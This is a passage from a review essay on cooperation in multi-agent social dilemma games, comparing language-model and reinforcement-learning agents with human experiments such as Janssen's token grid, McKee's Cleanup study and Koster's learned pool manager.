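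The rota has the same weakness. Suppose one of the ten owners installs a program that skips its cleaning shifts. The program has more time to collect apples and still benefits from the other nine's cleaning. It loses only the extra apples it would have collected as a result of its own cleaning. Testing copies of one program together cannot show whether a program gains by skipping its shifts. Melting Pot's scenarios could, because they put free riders beside the agents under test.

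The programs do solve a real coordination problem. Agents in Cleanup have to settle who cleans and when, and the groups that Leibo and colleagues trained often failed when every player was a copy of one member. A rota may be enough for an owner who controls all ten agents, but it does not explain how separate, selfish owners come to cooperate.

If two players know they reason alike, each may expect the other to make the same choice, and then cooperation looks better even to a selfish player. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. The score's effect on play in the prisoner's dilemma varied greatly between models, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. With more than two players, cooperation based on similarity became very difficult.

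Tewolde adds in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that random scores had much the same effect as scores from meaningful tests. The models' cooperation therefore did not depend on good evidence that their partner would make the same choice.

### Back to the payoff table

*CoopEval* returned to matrix games in 2026 to compare ways of making cooperation worthwhile. It used the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveller's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each was told to maximise its own points.

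In single games without added rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Turning off Gemini's reasoning made no difference, so reasoning did not make the newer models defect.

The experimenters then changed the rules in four ways. The prisoner's dilemma here has payoffs of R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3.

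- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player pays once this probability exceeds 1/2.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent history. A fuller version also includes the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediators.* Players may hand their move to a mediator. A good one cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.
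- *Contracts.* Players may agree on payments tied to their moves. If a defector must pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

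| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

*CoopEval* proves that selfish players can sustain cooperation in a Nash equilibrium under each of the added rules, so theory alone would not predict such different results. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to use because they make the consequences of a choice explicit, whereas with reputation the model has to interpret a history. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

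Tewolde also cautions that the ranking applies to these versions of the rules. Players in the reputation games had no shared standard for judging a past defection, and the vote on contracts may have helped, since one good proposal could serve everyone.

Selection favoured cooperation when games were repeated or included mediators or contracts, and favoured defection otherwise. Owners who copy the most profitable agent will therefore copy defectors unless the rules make cooperation more profitable than defection.

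Contracts also allowed exploitation. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, because payments can move points between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous.

### A disposition or a familiar puzzle?

A model may cooperate because it has a general tendency to, because it has worked out that cooperation benefits it, or because it recognises the game and recalls a typical answer. Disguising the game can help distinguish these explanations. Renaming the moves or multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the incentives, so a player that reasons from the payoffs should play as before.

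*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four open models on well-known games. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time, even with different payoffs. When the moves were called Circle and Square, all four models mixed them erratically. One model cooperated 2 per cent of the time when the prompt named the game, but always cooperated when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task.

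Other changes that should make no difference also affect how models play. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), all five models played differently when every payoff was multiplied by a constant. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which tested older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that switching from English to Vietnamese often reversed their behaviour. A cooperation rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendency to cooperate.

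*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that they played opponents no earlier tournament had included, developed distinct styles despite presumably being trained on the same literature, and sometimes worked through probabilities explicitly. The new opponents rule out replaying a memorised sequence of moves, but the game itself was still familiar, and differences in training could also explain the different styles.

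Presenting a game as a different scenario does not always change the result. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) presented repeated games as financial decisions by a chief executive, and its findings on how well models infer an opponent's strategy stayed the same.

Neutral labels may also fail to hide the game from a model. *CoopEval* called the moves A0 and A1, but in one recorded answer Gemini 3 Flash still identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". It then correctly derived its expected payoff as 2q + 1 − p, where p is its own chance of cooperating and q is its partner's, and chose to defect by setting p to zero. Recognizing the game and calculating the payoff both led to defection, so the answer doesn't show which one determined the model's choice.

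*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) proposes a sharper test. One version of its repeated dilemma changes the payoffs so that cooperating always earns more, which makes the famous answer, defection, wrong. The test separates models that respond to the payoffs, and so switch to cooperating, from those that follow a script and keep defecting.

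Instructions also make a model's choices harder to interpret. A model told to maximise its own points is doing as asked when it defects, so its defection is weak evidence of what it would do without that instruction. In Rehm's fishery, one sentence of framing could raise agents' support from 2.5 to 91 per cent for a law that removed the agents themselves.

The hidden rules in *OpenSocialJax* prevent a model from recalling which tool works, but it can still recognise the dilemma, and the prompt for the river game calls it Clean Up. However, Claude Opus 5.5 let apples regrow when playing with its own copies and stopped doing so among other models, which is hard to explain by a recalled answer or a fixed disposition. It wrote in its notes that it stopped because it had watched the others eat the apples it left.

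## Do the games predict how people behave?

Almost all the players so far have been programs, but the founding papers were also about people. Leibo and colleagues offered sequential social dilemmas as better models of real dilemmas than matrix games. Perolat and colleagues expected the results of their harvesting game to help explain how people manage shared resources, though they did not claim that the game was more realistic than standard game theory.

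A model of this kind can reproduce a pattern researchers have already seen in people, predict one nobody has looked for, or help someone design an intervention. Reproducing a known pattern is the weakest test of the model, because a researcher can adjust the game until the pattern appears. A new prediction is a stronger test because it can turn out to be wrong. An intervention can also fail, but it may succeed even when the model is wrong about why people act as they do.

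### Collecting tokens on a screen

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, 2010) describes the human experiment that Perolat and colleagues followed most closely. Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues divided 165 people into 33 groups of five. Each player steered a figure around a shared grid of 29 by 29 cells and picked up tokens worth 2 cents. The tokens' regrowth rate depended on how densely the remaining ones were spaced. A group that grabbed everything at once would collect only a few more than the 210 tokens it started with, while one that kept half the grid full for most of the four-minute period and cleared it at the end could collect about 665.

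Each group played six periods. In three of them, the players could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, they could send text messages before the period began, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. Some groups played the periods without these options first, and others played them last.

Groups that began with the bare version emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Perolat and colleagues' agents also caused a collapse as they became more skilled. Once people could talk, many groups agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time so that more would grow. In a statistical model of all 33 groups, the estimated gain from talking was 92 tokens a period, on a base of 298, and the estimated gain from fines was 4, too little to distinguish from zero. Groups that had talked kept up their harvests after the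 chat closed, unless they had also fined one another.

In earlier experiments, where players chose only how much to take or give, fines had often increased cooperation, and the reason for a fine was obvious. On the grid, a player might have been fined for their speed, location or total catch, and without chat they could not ask which. Players fined without any chat carried on as before, while those fined after a chat slowed down. This supports the claim that space and time matter, because a result from simpler games did not carry over to a richer one.

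The simulated harvesters reproduced the collapse. They also formed territories, as people did in a similar experiment by Janssen and Ostrom (2008). Hertz, Koster and colleagues, including Janssen and Leibo, note in their 2024 review *Beyond the Matrix* that people who could talk but not punish divided the space into equal regions. The agents instead drove one another out. Because the territories formed in different ways, the similar outcome reveals little about how people come to share a resource.

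The agents' recovery through conflict has no counterpart in the human experiment, because Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with temporary removal from the map. They considered removal more realistic because it affects the game itself and not only the scores. But removal also gives the apples time to regrow, whereas five people who fine one another all keep harvesting. The envious agents of 2018 did use fines, but each fine took 50 times as much from the target as from the shooter, compared with twice as much in Janssen's experiment. Talking before play helped people most, and the agents had no way to do it. The harvesting model thus reproduces part of a known pattern, but its account of how groups recover has not been tested on people.

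*Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) used a similar grid with four players, chat and fines to study how inexperienced groups design enforcement systems. In *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making* (2025), pairs of people foraged for small sums of money and spontaneously developed distinct cooperative and competitive strategies. People can therefore work out how to cooperate in a continuous game without labelled moves, but this does not show that learning agents would find the same strategies.

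### Being seen to clean

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, directly compared people and agents in Cleanup. They recruited 120 people, and trained 120 agents for each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, players could tell one another apart and knew how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, players looked much alike and could not reliably keep track of how much each had cleaned. People played in groups of five, with seven episodes in each condition, and earned half a penny per point. The order of the conditions varied between groups.

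The agents had a concern for reputation built into their reward:

r = reward from the game − α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The formula resembles inequity aversion but compares contributions instead of earnings. The average α was 2.7 and the average β was 0.18. An agent with these values would lose 10.8 if it cleaned 4 units less than the group's average, and about 0.7 if it cleaned 4 units more. McKee and colleagues interpret the larger penalty as a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the smaller one as a dislike of being exploited.

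Both agents and people cleaned more in the identifiable condition, and their groups collected more apples. Earlier experiments had already found that people contribute more when others can track their reputations. The agents' improvement is also unsurprising, because their reputational motive could take full effect only when they could see who had cleaned.

Earlier experiments had not shown how the groups would divide the work. Each player could take a stretch of the river, or the players could take turns going to the river. Both the agents and the people became less territorial and took turns more when they were identifiable. The next table shows how much of the variation in each measure the condition accounts for, after allowing for lasting differences between groups. Each percentage is calculated from the paper's test statistics as F divided by the sum of F and its residual degrees of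 freedom.

| Measure | Change when identifiable | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | more | 78% | 39% |
| Group's total reward | more | 87% | 22% |
| Territoriality in the river | less | 58% | 31% |
| Turn-taking | more | 71% | 9% |

The model correctly predicted the direction of all four changes. However, being identifiable explains most of the variation in the agents' turn-taking but less than a tenth of the variation in people's. People's behavior evidently varies between groups and between episodes in ways the model leaves out. The model can predict the direction in which human groups will change on average, but it predicts the behavior of any single group poorly.

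The prediction about turn-taking could have failed, because a different social motive can produce a different division of labour. In the successful inequity-averse groups of 2018, two of the five agents did much of the cleaning. But penalising agents for departing from the average encourages equal contributions, and taking turns is one of the few ways to equalise them without sending everyone to the river at once. Any motive that favours equal contributions might therefore have led to the same prediction. The match makes a concern for reputation a plausible explanation of what people did, but a simple sense of fair shares could also explain it. The later paper by Hughes and colleagues on people playing Cleanup comes from the same team, so it is not independent confirmation.

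### A learned rule for sharing out a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used reinforcement learning to design an intervention. Their game has no map. A pool starts with 200 units, and in every round a manager divides some or all of it among four players. Each player decides how much to give back and keeps the rest. What the players return grows by 40 per cent and goes into the pool, which holds at most 200 units. If the pool runs out, the game ends.

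Players must together return 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent, of what they receive to maintain the pool. If each receives 50, each has to return about 36 and can keep 14. A player who keeps all 50 gains an extra 36 immediately, while everyone shares the resulting loss to the pool.

The manager can discourage this through the way it allocates the pool. Koster and colleagues compared their learned rule with three fixed ones, which all fit one formula:

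eᵢ = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·cᵢ/Σcⱼ

Here eᵢ is what player i receives, R is the size of the pool, and cᵢ is what the player returned in the last round. With w = 1, everyone gets an equal share. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned, and w = 0.5 averages the two. From a full pool, a player who returned 30 per cent of the group's total gets 50 units under the equal rule, 60 under the proportional rule and 55 under the mixed one. A player who returned nothing gets 50, 0 and 25 under the same three rules.

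The first experiment had 640 participants, with 40 groups for each rule. The pool survived all 40 rounds in 5 per cent of games under the equal rule, 30 per cent under the mixed rule and 60 per cent under the proportional rule. Under the proportional rule, however, no game kept all four players to the end. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing, so they had nothing to return in the next round and were permanently excluded. Grim strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also punish a single defection permanently.

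To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played several hundred earlier games. They then trained a manager on these virtual players, rewarding it for the total the players kept over a whole game. When real people played under the learned manager, 65 per cent of games lasted to the end, and more than half of those games ended with all four players. The players kept about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, and shared it more equally.

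The learned manager shared more equally when the pool was fuller. It typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring the player back. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

They then wrote a simple rule that does much the same, by setting w = (R/200)²². At 200 units, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 it is 0.32, and at 150 it is below 0.002, so the rule is nearly proportional unless the pool is almost full. In a second experiment with new players, this rule and the learned manager both beat the proportional rule and did about equally well. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted this result, although the virtual players' training data included no games under the new rule.

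A third experiment, with 80 groups for each rule, compared the simple rule with a retrained manager. The players' total was larger under the manager, but people found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. The instructions probably contributed to this preference, because they explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the learned manager's objective. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row. The players' total rose from the first game to the third under the retrained manager and fell under the proportional rule, so the benefit did not depend on people being new to the game.

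This work, with 4,952 participants in all, is the best evidence that a model can guide an intervention in a human social dilemma. But its virtual players had learned to copy people, whereas the agents in Harvest and Cleanup learn from reward, so the result does not show that reward-trained agents could have predicted how people would respond. Koster and colleagues also point out that all the participants came from Britain and the United States, and that players of their game cannot take freely from the pool, whereas users of a real commons often can.

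### Slow learners that cannot talk

McKee and colleagues trained each of their agents for 100 million steps, while the human players had a tutorial and 14 episodes. Perolat and colleagues' agents took about 900 episodes to start ruining their orchard, while people without chat or fines did so in their first four minutes. A critic can conclude that trial and error from a random starting point is the wrong theory of how people behave in these games.

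The usual reply is that a model can share a mechanism with people even if it learns more slowly. People arrive in the laboratory knowing how to move through space, what a shared resource is and what others think of shirkers. Hertz and colleagues point out that evolution and a lifetime of experience have already shaped the human brain, while the agent starts as a blank slate. On this view, training stands in for that earlier learning, and only the agents' behaviour after training should be compared with people's.

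This defence works for McKee and colleagues' findings, which concern how trained groups share the work. It is less convincing for findings that depend on slow learning, such as the effects of network size in Wolfpack and of the pointless taboo. A person who understands the instructions may not need a larger brain to hunt with a partner, or extra practice to punish the right offender. The same doubt applies to the three phases that Perolat and colleagues' agents went through, if they are taken as the history of a human community.

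The absence of language is harder to justify, because talking had the largest effect in Janssen's experiment. Hertz and colleagues acknowledge that no model based on multi-agent reinforcement learning explains why talking helps. People may use it to coordinate, build trust or put pressure on one another, but experiments with people have not shown which of these matters most.

Some restraint is possible without language. In *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro (2026) let 15 chimpanzees, in pairs and in fours, use sticks to feed from a pool of yoghurt. Each group had one stick per animal and lost the yoghurt once it had removed every stick. Groups of four kept the yoghurt longer than pairs, and did better when their members were more tolerant of one another. Perolat and colleagues had already cited other species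 to argue that people may manage a commons with less sophisticated thinking than theorists assume. The chimpanzee results make that more plausible, though they do not show that people rely on the same simple learning.

Giving the players language does not by itself make them behave more like people either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* compared language models with results from human experiments. People typically cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of choices in the prisoner's dilemma, and none of the models fell within that range. A simple trial-and-error learner did, at 42 per cent, but the match did not carry over to a repeated public goods game. People's contributions usually decline in that game, while the learner's fell by only 3 per cent of its endowment. A model of a player who contributes as long as others do reproduced the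 decline, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent, but ten of the eleven language models did not.
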